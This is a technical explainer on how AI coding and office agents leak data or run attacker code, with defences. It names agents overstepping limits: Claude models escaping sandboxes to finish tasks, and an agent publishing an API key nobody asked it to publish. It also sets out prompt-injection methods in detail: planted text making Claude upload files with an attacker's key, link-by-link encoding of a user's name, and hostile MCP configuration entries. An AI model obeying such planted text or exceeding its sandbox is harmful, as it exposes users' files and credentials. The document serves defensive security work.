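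Rehberger planted instructions in a document and had Claude summarize it. Claude saved the user's most recent conversation to a file, then ran code that uploaded the file to Rehberger's account with his key. He could repeat the upload, sending up to 30 megabytes each time, as much as 20,000 of the 1,500-byte requests above. The attack worked at the first attempt, but Claude then refused for a while, partly because a key in plain text looked suspicious, until Rehberger found a version of the instructions that it accepted.

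The list of permitted hosts could not have stopped this, because an honest upload and the theft differ only in the key.

| Part of the request | Honest upload | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Host | `api.anthropic.com` | `api.anthropic.com` |
| Operation | Store a file | Store a file |
| Key | The user's | The attacker's |

A domain check establishes which company will receive the data, but the user's safety depended on whose account at that company would receive it. Any service that lets outsiders open accounts has this gap, including most services useful to an agent. The SharePoint address that Aim Labs found first is another example, because Microsoft had permitted every customer's site.

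Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such leaks are in scope and blamed a process error. Its documentation had already warned users of the risk and advised them to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. That is weak protection, because an upload takes moments and the user has no particular reason to be watching.

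The same route still worked in January 2026, when PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated it in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic had released as a preview two days earlier. The user gave Cowork a folder of property documents and a file with hidden text, and Cowork uploaded a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to the attacker's account without asking for approval. That demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but PromptArmor also succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a scenario with a software developer. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and promised an update to Cowork's virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

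In March, Luz (2026) used the Files API again in *Claudy Day*, this time against an ordinary claude.ai session with no extra tools connected. The planted text came from a link that filled in the user's prompt and hid part of it. An attacker could spread that link by buying a Google advertisement showing a claude.com address, which then forwarded the visitor elsewhere. Google checked the advertisement's address by host name, so its check failed for the same reason as the list in the sandbox. Anthropic fixed the hidden-prompt flaw, but the other problems were still being worked on, according to the page, which was last updated on 27 May.

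Anthropic eventually changed the check for Cowork. InfoQ (2026) reports that a proxy, a program that the virtual machine's traffic must pass through, now accepts only the session token that Anthropic issued to that machine. A request with someone else's key fails even though the host is on the list. The proxy also blocks headers related to server-side fetching, in which the receiving company's servers retrieve an address on the caller's behalf, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. Rehberger had proposed a similar fix in October, which was to let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

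### Lists of permitted domains

An allowlist of domains still stops planted text from sending data straight to an unknown server. In EchoLeak, it forced Aim Labs to look for a Microsoft service that would relay the request. The amount of data that can still leak depends on what the permitted hosts can do. A host leaks very little if it never forwards requests and doesn't let outsiders open accounts. Claude's default list included GitHub and the public package registries, which do let outsiders open accounts, and Rehberger thought it quite possible that other hosts on the list allowed similar attacks.

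OpenAI notes that a link can also begin on a trusted domain and end on the attacker's, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors. Software can check each step of the redirect, but that would not have helped against the Teams service, which made the second request from Microsoft's servers.

Long lists of permitted domains also tend to contain mistakes, and strict ones irritate people. OpenAI argues that frequent false alarms teach users to click through warnings without reading them. *The Read-Only Lie*, an essay on the personal blog dyb.mataroa.blog, lists a June 2026 flaw in Claude Code that let data leave through the pre-approved domain of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic took the domain off the list, which closes the leak but also removes pre-approved access to the site.

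### Refusing addresses that the model composed

A developer can check where the whole address came from instead of judging the host. Anthropic's `web_fetch` tool, as Willison (2026) described it in July, opens only exact addresses that the user typed or that the accompanying search tool returned. If Claude follows planted instructions to add the user's answers to the end of an address, ordinary code refuses the fetch because the new address came from neither source. This provenance check does not depend on the model recognizing the trick.

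The rule stops an attacker from putting arbitrary data in an address, but the agent still chooses which permitted address to fetch. If an attacker has prepared N addresses and the agent fetches one of them, the server's operator learns which one. Each fetch therefore reveals at most log₂ N bits on average, and it reveals that much only when all N addresses are equally likely. The table applies this limit to a 128-bit key, a common length for a secret.

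| Addresses the agent can choose from | Bits per fetch, at most | Fetches needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 128 |
| 27 | 4.75 | 27 |
| 36 | 5.17 | 25 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 11 |
| Any address of 2,000 characters | 12,000 | 1 |

Ayush Paul used the 27-address case against Claude in July 2026. At that time, `web_fetch` also followed links inside pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site for an invented coffee shop that showed Claude, but not ordinary visitors, a message claiming that AI assistants had to find their user's profile by moving through the site letter by letter. Each page offered 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. Claude spelled out the user's name, employer and home city by following these links, and the site's log recorded every step.

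*The Read-Only Lie* puts the total at 143 bits, or less than 18 bytes, based on about 30 characters at 4.75 bits each. A single address composed by the model could have carried more than 80 times as much. The small capacity did not protect the user, because a name and an employer are short. The site also obtained Paul's home city, which he had never told Claude. Claude had inferred it from the name of a school programming contest.

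Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it fixed it by no longer letting `web_fetch` follow links inside fetched pages. Claude can still open search results. An attacker with several pages in the results for one query could in principle have Claude choose among them, and choosing one page out of ten reveals about 3.3 bits. The attacker would need to know roughly what Claude will search for, or plant text that tells Claude what to search for.

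The fix also stops an agent from reading the next page of a manual, because the agent can no longer follow links. *The Read-Only Lie* proposes letting agents follow links only on domains that the user names in the conversation, which requires one extra confirmation. This would protect a user who comes across a hostile site in search results, but not one who asks Claude to look at the coffee shop's site, because that user has named the attacker's domain.

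### Fetching only addresses already public

OpenAI announced a broader rule on 28 January 2026. ChatGPT automatically loads a web address only if OpenAI's crawler has already seen that exact address. The crawler records public web addresses as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations. If it has not seen the address, ChatGPT either looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

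Letting the agent open only addresses already in a web crawler's index works because an address that was public before the conversation could not have had the user's secret written into it. This check would have stopped EchoLeak, since no crawler could have recorded a Teams address containing one company's confidential text. It is also much less restrictive than a list of approved sites, because the agent can open any page in the index.

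An attacker can still leak data by choosing among existing addresses, now on a larger scale. Rehberger points out that the owner of a medium-sized blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and could use thousands. An attacker with 4,096 indexed pages gets 12 bits per fetch. A single fetch can reveal a four-digit code if the attacker has prepared 10,000 pages, or the answer to a yes-or-no question if the attacker has prepared two. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* recounts how Radware, a security company, used the one-page-per-character method against an earlier ChatGPT safeguard.

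Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or caching each page for a few minutes so that a second visit never reaches the server. Even without repeats, an attacker with 36 pages can still encode data in the order of the visits. The 36! possible orders can carry about 138 bits, nearly the total that Paul's site collected, compared with about 186 bits for 36 fetches with repeats allowed. The main benefit of blocking repeats is that the leak stops once the attacker runs out of pages.

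OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents quiet leaks through the address. The rule does not make a page's content trustworthy or cover data that travels in the body of a request. Rehberger's upload to the Files API would pass such a check, because the address for uploads is the same for everyone and the stolen file is in the body. As far as Rehberger understands, an address the user types into the chat also counts as safe. He also warns that some teams at OpenAI might not use the check, since the company left an earlier version out of its Mac and iPhone apps.

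In March 2026, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* described the check as the layer for cases where the model has already been fooled. OpenAI says most attacks fail because the model refuses, but one that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of the tests. It was an email that posed as routine staff business and asked for an employee's name and address. When the software detects that ChatGPT is about to send something it learned in the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. This tells the user more than a warning about an unfamiliar link would, but someone who believes the email may confirm anyway. Google also uses address filtering and user confirmation as fixed rules outside the model, though Gavish does not say which addresses the filter rejects.

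### Limits enforced outside the model

These checks work only if the agent uses the tool that contains them. An agent that can run code can open its own connections, so the developer also needs to limit the network around it. Anthropic says such limits matter even without an attacker, because its Claude models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

A firewall is the simplest limit, but it normally filters by address and port, so if it permits Anthropic's servers, it permits every operation and every account there. A proxy that can read the requests can also check the operation and the key, which is how Anthropic closed the Files API route in Cowork. But the proxy needs a separate rule for each service. A rule that ties Anthropic traffic to the user's own session does not stop an agent from using a stranger's key for a package registry. The network also has to block direct DNS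 lookups, because an agent could otherwise send out data in host names, 125 bytes at a time, without making a web request.

Developers often keep the user's passwords and keys outside the sandbox as well. Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), explains that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever the cause. This protects the credentials but not the user's documents, which the agent needs for its work. It would not have stopped Rehberger either, because he supplied his own key in the planted text.

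A proxy can also stop the agent from choosing addresses by giving every request a fixed form, but then the agent can hardly browse. *The Read-Only Lie* suggests looking for suspicious sequences instead, such as quick fetches from one site in which each path is one character longer than the last. This would have caught Paul's site before it received the full name. An attacker who knew the rule could evade it by using unrelated page names of equal length.

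Information can leak even when every address is legitimate and nobody has planted any text. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues) studies agents that research a topic by browsing the web. These agents visit 70 to 140 domains per request, far more than a person would, and with distinctive timing. An observer who sees only the network traffic, such as an internet provider or a company firewall, can infer what the user asked from this pattern.

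## A secrets file inside the permitted folder

Developers often confine an agent's file tool to one project folder to limit what the agent can read and therefore leak. The standard example is the filesystem server that Anthropic published with MCP. Whoever installs it lists the allowed directories in a configuration file, and the server should refuse to read, write or list anything outside them. A schema that declares `path` as a plain string can't enforce this limit, so the server's code has to check on each call that the path is inside an allowed directory.

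### The containment check

Suppose that the permitted folder is `/home/ana/shop`, which contains the code of Ana's online shop, and that the agent makes this call:

```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "arguments": { "path": "/home/ana/shop/src/../README.md" }
}
```

A sound check has three steps.

1. **Resolve the path.** The server turns the request into an absolute path and removes detours such as `..`, which means "go up one folder". The result here is `/home/ana/shop/README.md`.
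2. **Follow links.** A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that leads to another place on the disk. The server asks the operating system where the path really ends.
3. **Compare with the permitted root.** The final location must be the permitted folder itself, or must begin with that folder's path followed by a slash.

A file that the agent is about to create has no location to look up yet, so the server checks the folder that will contain it.

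Until July 2025, Anthropic's server got this wrong in two ways. *EscapeRoute* describes both flaws, which Beber found for the security company Cymulate. In the first, CVE-2025-53110, the server checked only whether the path began with the same characters as the permitted folder, without a slash at the end, so it would have treated `/home/ana/shop-backup` as part of `/home/ana/shop`. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public database, rates the severity at 7.3 out of 10.

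The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, was in the error handling. The server raised an error when a link led outside the permitted folder, but the code that caught the error was meant for files that did not exist yet, and it treated both cases the same way. It then checked the folder containing the link, which passed, and allowed the access. Beber used this to read `/etc/sudoers`, the system file that lists who has administrator rights, and to write a file that macOS ran at the next login.

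| Requested path | Where it leads | Check before July 2025 | Sound check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/shop/src/main.py` | The same file | Allows | Allows |
| `/home/ana/shop/../.ssh/config` | `/home/ana/.ssh/config` | Refuses | Refuses |
| `/home/ana/shop-backup/users.csv` | The same file | Allows | Refuses |
| `/home/ana/shop/notes`, a link | `/home/ana/.ssh/config` | Allows | Refuses |
| `/home/ana/shop/.env` | The same file | Allows | Allows |

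In Beber's demonstrations, the attacker typed the requests to Claude and, for the second flaw, also used an account on the machine to create the link. Planted text could have exploited the first flaw without an account, but only if a neighbouring folder happened to have a matching name. Anthropic released the fix on 1 July 2025, three months after Beber's report. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) includes a 2 July assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that recorded no exploitation, but most people did not yet know of the flaw.

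### What a sound check lets through

The last row of the table is the same in both columns. A `.env` file holds settings that a program reads when it starts, often including a database password or the key to a paid service, and by convention it sits at the top of the project folder. Git keeps a configuration file in the same folder, and that file contains an access token if somebody put one in the repository's address. A build log contains whatever the build printed, including any secrets.

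A request for any of these files is schema-valid and inside the permitted folder. Whether Ana authorized it depends on what she asked for. Opening `.env` is a sensible first step if she wants to know why the shop can't connect to its database, but the agent would make an identical call if a planted sentence in a bug report sent it to that file. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* documentation acknowledges that its protections do not stop an attacker who already knows that the project contains a secret, because the agent's file-reading tool will bring the secret into the model's context.

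*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces copies of a key from the context into the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Planted text can then make the agent send the key out through a permitted web address. Even if the agent never opens the file, secrets enter the context when a program prints them to its standard output. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that existing secret scanners do not cover that channel.

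### A leak with no attacker

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an accidental leak. A developer asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an older one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains an API key, which the agent publishes with the rest of the project. The researchers observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, even though they had made the agent aware that the file held a key.

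The user asked for both steps, and both paths stayed inside the permitted folder. But the user never said to publish the key, and would surely have objected if asked. A provenance check would not flag either call, because none of the values came from an untrusted source.

To compare defences, Adam and colleagues recorded the session and replayed it in two versions, one where the copied file held the key and one where it only switched on more detailed error reports, so publishing it was harmless. A sandbox with one fixed policy around the whole tool server let both versions through. It could have stopped the leak only by cutting off the network, which would have kept the agent from publishing anything. Their prototype sets new limits before each call. When the file held a key, the prototype could either disable the network for the publishing step or hide the file from that step, and hiding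 the file still let the rest of the project be published.

The prototype got both versions right, but it relied on an assumed "oracle" to write the policy for each call, including the judgement that the file was sensitive. A deployed system would have to make that judgement itself. The test covered only one recorded session per version, so it shows that the leak can happen but not how often.

### How many secrets there are to find

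The largest count is from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits made during 2025. GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked credentials, so a large and growing number is good for its business.

It reports growth of 34% in a year. Public commits grew by 43% over the same period, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. The increase is 21% if measured against GitGuardian's earlier total for 2024, 23.77 million, which Kenney and colleagues quote.

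GitGuardian also searched MCP configuration files on public GitHub and found 24,008 unique secrets, 2,117 (8.8%) of which it confirmed were valid. The real share may be higher, because many passwords and custom tokens can't be tested automatically. The company blames instructions in popular setup guides to paste keys straight into these files. Server design also contributes. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% require credentials and 53% rely on static keys or tokens.

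For an agent working inside a company, the more relevant figure is that GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian can presumably scan internal repositories only with the owner's permission, so its sample may not be typical. Even so, it seems ordinary for a private project folder to contain a key.

Coding agents may be adding to the number of secrets in repositories. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, about twice the 1.5% average for public GitHub. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool alone, since developers decide what to accept and publish. Projects built with AI assistance may also use more services that need keys, which would raise the rate regardless of who wrote the code.

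### Lists of forbidden names

The simplest remedy is a list of file names that the tool refuses to open, starting with `.env`. This blocks the most obvious request, but it misses secrets in files whose names don't suggest they contain any.

Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* documents a secrets file that few people would think to list. When a user tells Claude Code to "allow always" a shell command, the program records the exact command, including any password or token in it, in `.claude/settings.local.json` inside the project folder. Lakera, which sells AI security products, monitored about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. It found this settings file in 428 of them, and 33 of the files contained credentials that developers had published by accident, including npm logins and GitHub tokens.

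A list of banned filenames can miss build logs, which have no standard name. It also misses copies of secrets files made under new names, and an agent that sets up projects makes such copies routinely. A ban on `.env` also blocks the harmless version of the file in the experiment by Adam and colleagues. Scanning file contents for text that looks like a key would help with some of this, but a scanner can't recognize an unfamiliar format, and a database password can be any string.

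### Read limits from the operating system

A list inside the file tool also restricts only that tool, so an agent that can run shell commands can print the same file another way. The operating system can close this gap by blocking every process inside a boundary from reading the file, whichever command the agent runs.

Claude Code has a sandbox of this kind, but according to Anthropic's documentation it is off by default. When a user turns it on, shell commands can still read almost the entire computer, including credential files, because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to protect and the user has to name them. The sandbox covers only shell commands, not Claude's own file tools or local MCP servers. The filesystem server would therefore run with the user's full access, and its containment check would be the only limit on it.

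A read limit in the sandbox settings does not apply to Claude's built-in Read tool, but a rule that denies a file to the Read tool also applies in the sandbox, so the rule is the better choice. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole program in a container or virtual machine, but the `.env` file will still be there if the developer makes the project folder available inside. Anthropic warns that read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials, and suggests copying in only the source files the agent needs.

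A more basic problem with read limits is that programs need their secrets. Ana's test suite needs the database password in `.env`, so the tests fail if the operating system blocks that file. If it allows access, the agent can run a command that prints the password.

### Attaching the key outside the workspace

A separate service can resolve this by holding the real key and adding it to requests after they leave the agent's environment. Claude Code offers a version called masking:

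1. A program in the sandbox looks up its key and gets a meaningless placeholder.
2. It sends a request with the placeholder in it.
3. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the destination is on the user's list, swaps in the real key and forwards the request.

A leaked placeholder is useless to an attacker, but the proxy must decrypt the traffic to replace the placeholder with the real secret. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file outright, so tools that depend on that file don't work inside the sandbox.

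Masking would have only partly prevented the leak that Adam and colleagues observed. If the agent copied the configuration file with a sandboxed shell command on Linux, the copy would contain the placeholder and the agent could publish it safely. If the agent used its file tools, which run outside the sandbox, the copy would contain the real key. If the developer never puts the key in the workspace, the key's safety doesn't depend on which tool the agent uses.

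Kenney and colleagues tested a service built that way. The agent names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and a vault adds the key to requests for that connector's host. An authenticated GitHub request succeeded, and the researchers found no key in the sandbox's environment variables or in 12 common file locations. Three outside services that echo back what they receive also returned no key. All 16 probes gave the expected results. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they present the study as a small functional check. They did not test redirects or a compromised destination.

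They also call such a vault necessary but insufficient, because an agent without the key can still have the vault use it. If the GitHub connector has permission to delete repositories, planted text can get one deleted. On the researchers' own rating scale, the vault lowered the threat of a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowered the threat of an over-privileged connector only from 20 to 15.

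Some services therefore check the operation as well. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy in the web version of Claude Code that inspects each Git request, for instance to confirm that it pushes to the configured branch, before attaching the GitHub token. A check on the branch alone would still pass a push that contains a secrets file. NVIDIA's router for calls to AI models discards any key the sandbox supplies and adds the real one. That would have blocked Rehberger's trick of uploading files with his own key, as long as the agent had no other route to the same host.

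A vault can only protect keys that authenticate requests. A private key that a program uses locally to sign files has to be readable. A developer who moves a key to a vault without revoking the old one also leaves a working copy in the repository's history, where the agent can still find it. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

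## A written file that an editor or agent then obeys

A coding agent can write to files in a project folder, and some of those files control other software. A code editor, for example, may open a settings file and start the programs listed there. If planted text leads the agent to change such a file, the write can be schema-valid and inside the permitted folder but still cause harm when the editor then acts on the file.

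### From a permitted write to a running program

Software that uses MCP keeps a configuration file listing its MCP servers. Many of these servers run on the user's own machine. The editor starts each one as an ordinary program and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output, an arrangement that MCP calls the STDIO transport. The file therefore has to name a program to start. An honest entry, for a server that lets the agent search the user's notes, might look like this:

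```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "notes": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["notes_server.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

Suppose Ana works on her online shop in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor can read this list from `.cursor/mcp.json` in the project folder. To add an entry, the agent calls its file-writing tool with that path and with the text above as `content`. The path passes even a sound containment check, and a typical schema only requires both arguments to be strings. An attacker who controls the `command` line can run a program of their choice with Ana's permissions. The agent doesn't need a tool for running commands, because the editor starts the program.

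The `content` argument can determine what runs, because the editor runs what the file names. Whether a write is safe also depends on the path, which is often known only when the call arrives. Adam and colleagues contrast a test file in the workspace, which an agent may reasonably write, with the start-up file that a command shell runs whenever it opens. The same line of code writes both files, so analysing the tool's code in advance can't distinguish them. Their prototype therefore sets its limits separately for each call.

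Approval settings are vulnerable in the same way if the agent can write to the file that stores them, because planted text could lead the agent to loosen them.

### CVE-2025-54135

Until July 2025, an attacker could do this to Cursor with a chat message. Aim Labs, the group that found EchoLeak, discovered the flaw and named it CurXecute. Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, describes the sequence:

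1. A developer connects Cursor to an MCP server that fetches outside text. Abu's example is a server for Slack, a workplace chat service.
2. The attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel.
3. The agent reads the message, which persuades it to "improve" the MCP configuration by adding an entry.
4. Cursor saves the suggested edit to disk and starts the program named in the new entry.

The developer could still reject the edit on screen, but the program had already run. In Abu's demonstration the program only created a file, but it could have been anything the developer had permission to run, including software that steals data or encrypts the disk for ransom.

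The official record, MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), explains the flaw differently. Cursor let the agent write files in the project without approval, unless it was editing an existing dotfile (a file whose name begins with a full stop, usually used for settings). Creating a new dotfile needed no approval, so a project that already had an MCP configuration was safer than one without. The two accounts also name different files, Abu's in the user's home folder and MITRE's in the project. On MITRE's account, Cursor needed to extend its approval rule to new dotfiles, while on Abu's it also had to stop acting on edits before the developer had decided.

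Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a patch into its main code the next day. Users did not get the patch until version 1.3, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 29 July. Aim Labs published its account on 1 August. MITRE published its record of the flaw on 5 August, with a severity of 8.6 out of 10. MITRE lists 1.3.9 as the first safe version, whereas Abu lists 1.3, so 1.3.9 is the safer one to go by. CISA had recorded no exploitation by 5 August.

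### A dispute over who must check the command

Cursor's patch did not change MCP itself. On 15 April 2026, OX Security, which sells software security tools, argued that the real fault is in MCP. According to its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, the official MCP libraries, which developers use to build clients and servers, will run any command that reaches their STDIO configuration. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* adds that the libraries don't first check whether the command starts an MCP server. If it doesn't, the developer gets an error message, but only after the command has run.

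The company's headline figures are 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. They are not equally solid:

- Downloads don't count users, because automated builds fetch the same package again and again.
- OX Security found the 7,000 servers by scanning public internet addresses for machines with the STDIO transport active. A server that only starts tools from a fixed list is in no danger unless an outsider can change the list.
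- The 200,000 is an extrapolation from those 7,000, as VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains.

The firmer evidence comes from OX Security, which ran commands on six live commercial platforms and obtained more than ten CVE numbers for separate products. Most of these cases involve web applications that let a stranger submit an MCP configuration directly, without planting any text. One example is LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, and OX Security found over 915 copies of it open to the internet.

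A smaller group of cases involves agents. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* names five coding assistants in which planted text could change the configuration: Windsurf, Claude Code, Cursor, Google's Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot. Only Windsurf received a CVE number, because only Windsurf made the change without asking. In the demonstration, the victim copied a harmless-looking prompt from the attacker's website, and the site then served different text to Windsurf. Windsurf altered its MCP configuration without showing the user the change, and the new entry ran at once. OX Security describes the attack as needing no user interaction. The victim did not have to approve the change, but did have to visit the site and copy the prompt.

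Anthropic declined to change the protocol. It told OX Security that this was not a valid vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. By OX Security's own account, Claude Code and three of the other four assistants do require this permission. Windsurf does not, and Cursor did not before the 2025 patch. Anthropic's argument also doesn't address the web applications, where the attacker submits the configuration.

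VentureBeat gives a fuller argument for Anthropic's position. The STDIO transport exists to start local programs, so anyone who can edit the configuration already has the right to run commands on that machine. Restricting what the transport may start would either break it or move the problem into whatever program it starts. This reasoning works when a person edits the file but fails when an agent does, because the agent has write permission while somebody else may have chosen the text it writes. The agent is then a confused deputy, and the right to edit the file no longer shows that the user wanted the command.

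Much then depends on how informed the user's approval is. OX Security objects that people may allow the edit without knowing what the file contains or is for. Adam and colleagues likewise object that permission prompts assume a user who sees a command understands its effect. Ana would better understand what she was authorizing if the prompt asked whether Cursor may start a named program, with its arguments, instead of whether the agent may edit `mcp.json`.

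OX Security proposed two changes to the libraries. Developers could list the commands that users may choose from, or they could be required to set a flag acknowledging that arbitrary commands will run. In its own tests, OX Security got past lists of permitted program names in Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents, because some of the permitted programs can run a further command given in their arguments. A useful list would have to specify the arguments too. The flag would do little to protect an editor's users, because the editor's maker would set it once for every entry, including any that an attacker planted.

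Anthropic revised its security policy nine days after OX Security first contacted it in January 2026, and now advises caution with STDIO adapters. The researchers say this fixed nothing. The policy warns web developers who read it, but the warning does not reach users of coding assistants, who never see the library.

### Lines planted in memory

A planted line can also cause harm without naming a program. Many agents begin each session by reading a file of standing instructions, and some record the user's preferences and facts about the work in memory files. If planted text causes the agent to add a line to one of these files, nothing visible happens. The line takes effect in a later session, when the agent reads it as part of its own notes.

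By then the agent may have no record that the line came from a web page. The page may not be in the context at all, so a filter that scans incoming material during the later session finds nothing suspicious. The line may not have looked suspicious when it first arrived either. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a network administration document that describes re-entering one's password at an outside address as standard procedure, which the agent stores as network policy. Like the message that gave a new address for Dana, the document contains only a false claim.

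The same paper tests the attack in two stages. An agent first carries out a task that involves the planted text, and the researchers then search its memory for the instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a separate session, they ask a related question and check whether the answer reflects what the agent stored. Scoring the stages separately is useful because an agent can store an instruction that it never acts on.

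Researchers disagree about how hard the first stage is. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil and Sunku (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with four models in a simulated workspace. They found it difficult to use outside content to make an agent overwrite its own memory files. However, attacks that used instructions already in those files could succeed in both the current session and later ones, though success varied widely by model and by the attacker's goal.

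*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports much more success with an attack that hides instructions in otherwise harmless sources and induces the agent to save them. Its average success rates, labelled ISR and C-ASR, were 73.7% and 55.5% on OpenClaw and 66.9% and 81.7% on Claude Code. Both studies tested Claude Code, so the product alone can't explain the gap. The gap may come from the wording of the planted text, the models, or the difference between overwriting a file and adding to it. The resistance that Gadgil and Sunku saw may therefore not hold against better-written text.

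They do agree that a line is dangerous once it is in the file. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* also tested a defence in the agent's prompt, which substantially reduced the number of planted lines that reached memory but gave limited protection against those already there. Such a defence needs to be in place before the agent reads anything hostile, and a user who adds it later also has to inspect the existing files.

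### Guarding the files that software obeys

The defences differ mainly in the point at which they intervene.

| Defence | How it works | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Protected paths | The tool refuses to write to listed files, or asks a person first | A write by another route, such as a shell command, or to a file missing from the list |
| Treating configuration as code | A person reviews each change, and the programs it starts run in a sandbox | A change that takes effect before the review |
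| Asking for trust again | The editor asks before it starts anything from a changed entry | A change to the program that an unchanged entry starts |
| Configuration outside the writable folder | The agent has no permission to write where the file is | A second configuration file, inside the project, that the editor also reads |

Protected paths are the most direct remedy for the Cursor flaw as MITRE describes it, but it is hard to decide which files to protect. Configuration files belong on the list, but build scripts and tests also run eventually, and writing them is the agent's job. Configuration still warrants stricter treatment because Cursor started a new MCP entry as soon as it was written to disk, whereas somebody normally has to start a build or a test, which gives the user another chance to object.

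Reviewing configuration as carefully as code would have failed for the same reason, because the program ran while the developer was still looking at the suggested edit. The review has to happen before the file takes effect. VentureBeat quotes Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, who recommends treating STDIO configuration like shell access to a live system, refusing everything by default and sandboxing each server. The sandbox limits the damage if the reviewer misses something.

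A user's approval can also outlast the command it was given for. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-54136*, for the security company Check Point, that Cursor asked for approval the first time it loaded an MCP entry and then tied that approval only to the entry's name. Anyone who could edit a shared configuration, including one in a downloaded repository, could get a harmless command approved and later replace it with a malicious one. Since version 1.3, Cursor asks again after any change to the configuration, even an added space.

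This check applies no matter who made the change, so it also covers edits by a colleague or through a shell command. However, it only prompts the developer when the configuration entry changes. In the notes example, Ana's approval covers `python` and `notes_server.py`. If planted text later makes the agent rewrite `notes_server.py`, the entry stays the same, so Cursor doesn't ask again. An editor could detect this by also recording a fingerprint of the program file, but the developer would then get another prompt after each update to that file.

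Moving the configuration out of the project helps only if the agent can't write to the new location. The file in Abu's account was already in the home folder, outside any project, but Cursor could still change it because it ran with all the developer's permissions. The operating system, or a tool that checks every write, has to enforce that restriction.

Cursor's changes are the best documented. It requires approval for new dotfiles as of version 1.3.9 and renewed approval for changed MCP entries as of 1.3. OX Security's 2026 advisory indicates that Claude Code, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot also required at least one user action before a change to the MCP configuration. According to the advisory, the makers of all four products regarded the remaining behaviour as expected. The advisory lists every version of Windsurf as affected, and VentureBeat had no confirmation of a fix as of 1 May 2026.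 Neither account reports that any of the five products keeps its configuration where the agent cannot write.

These defences fit memory files less well. An MCP configuration changes rarely, so a prompt at each change is tolerable, but an agent with a memory is supposed to update it constantly. Protecting the path would disable the feature, and users would soon stop reading a prompt for every line. Gadgil and Sunku call for defences that guard memory updates without removing useful adaptation. One possibility is to store each line's source with it, so that the agent treats text from the user as an instruction and text from a web page as a claim. These source labels would have to survive when the agent summarizes its notes, which can merge the two into one sentence.

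## A repository or package that runs code when fetched

Files that control what software does can also come from outside, in a repository that an agent clones or a package that it installs. The tool call then contains only an address or a name, and any code is in the fetched files. Whether that code runs depends on the program that fetches the files and the program that opens them.

### What a clone copies

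Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, can run scripts called hooks at set points, such as just before a commit. It keeps hooks and settings in a folder named `.git`, and some settings also specify programs to run. Cloning a repository downloads its files and history but creates a new `.git` folder without the original's hooks and settings, so an ordinary clone should not run any code written by the repository's owner.

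An article by grith on coding agents recounts a way around this that Justin Steven described in 2022. A bare repository keeps its records and settings in a plain folder instead of in `.git`. An attacker can put one inside another repository, so that its settings arrive with the ordinary files, and Git may apply them when a command runs in that folder. Git's developers regard such settings as features and had no plans to change them. Git 2.38.0, released in October 2022, added an option to refuse these nested repositories, but users have to turn it on. Claw Times, summarizing press reports, says that Cursor fixed a flaw of this type in February 2026 (CVE-2026-26268), in which the nested repository contained a malicious hook. Agents are more exposed to this attack than people because they run Git commands in folders that their users never look at.

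### A path that changes after the check

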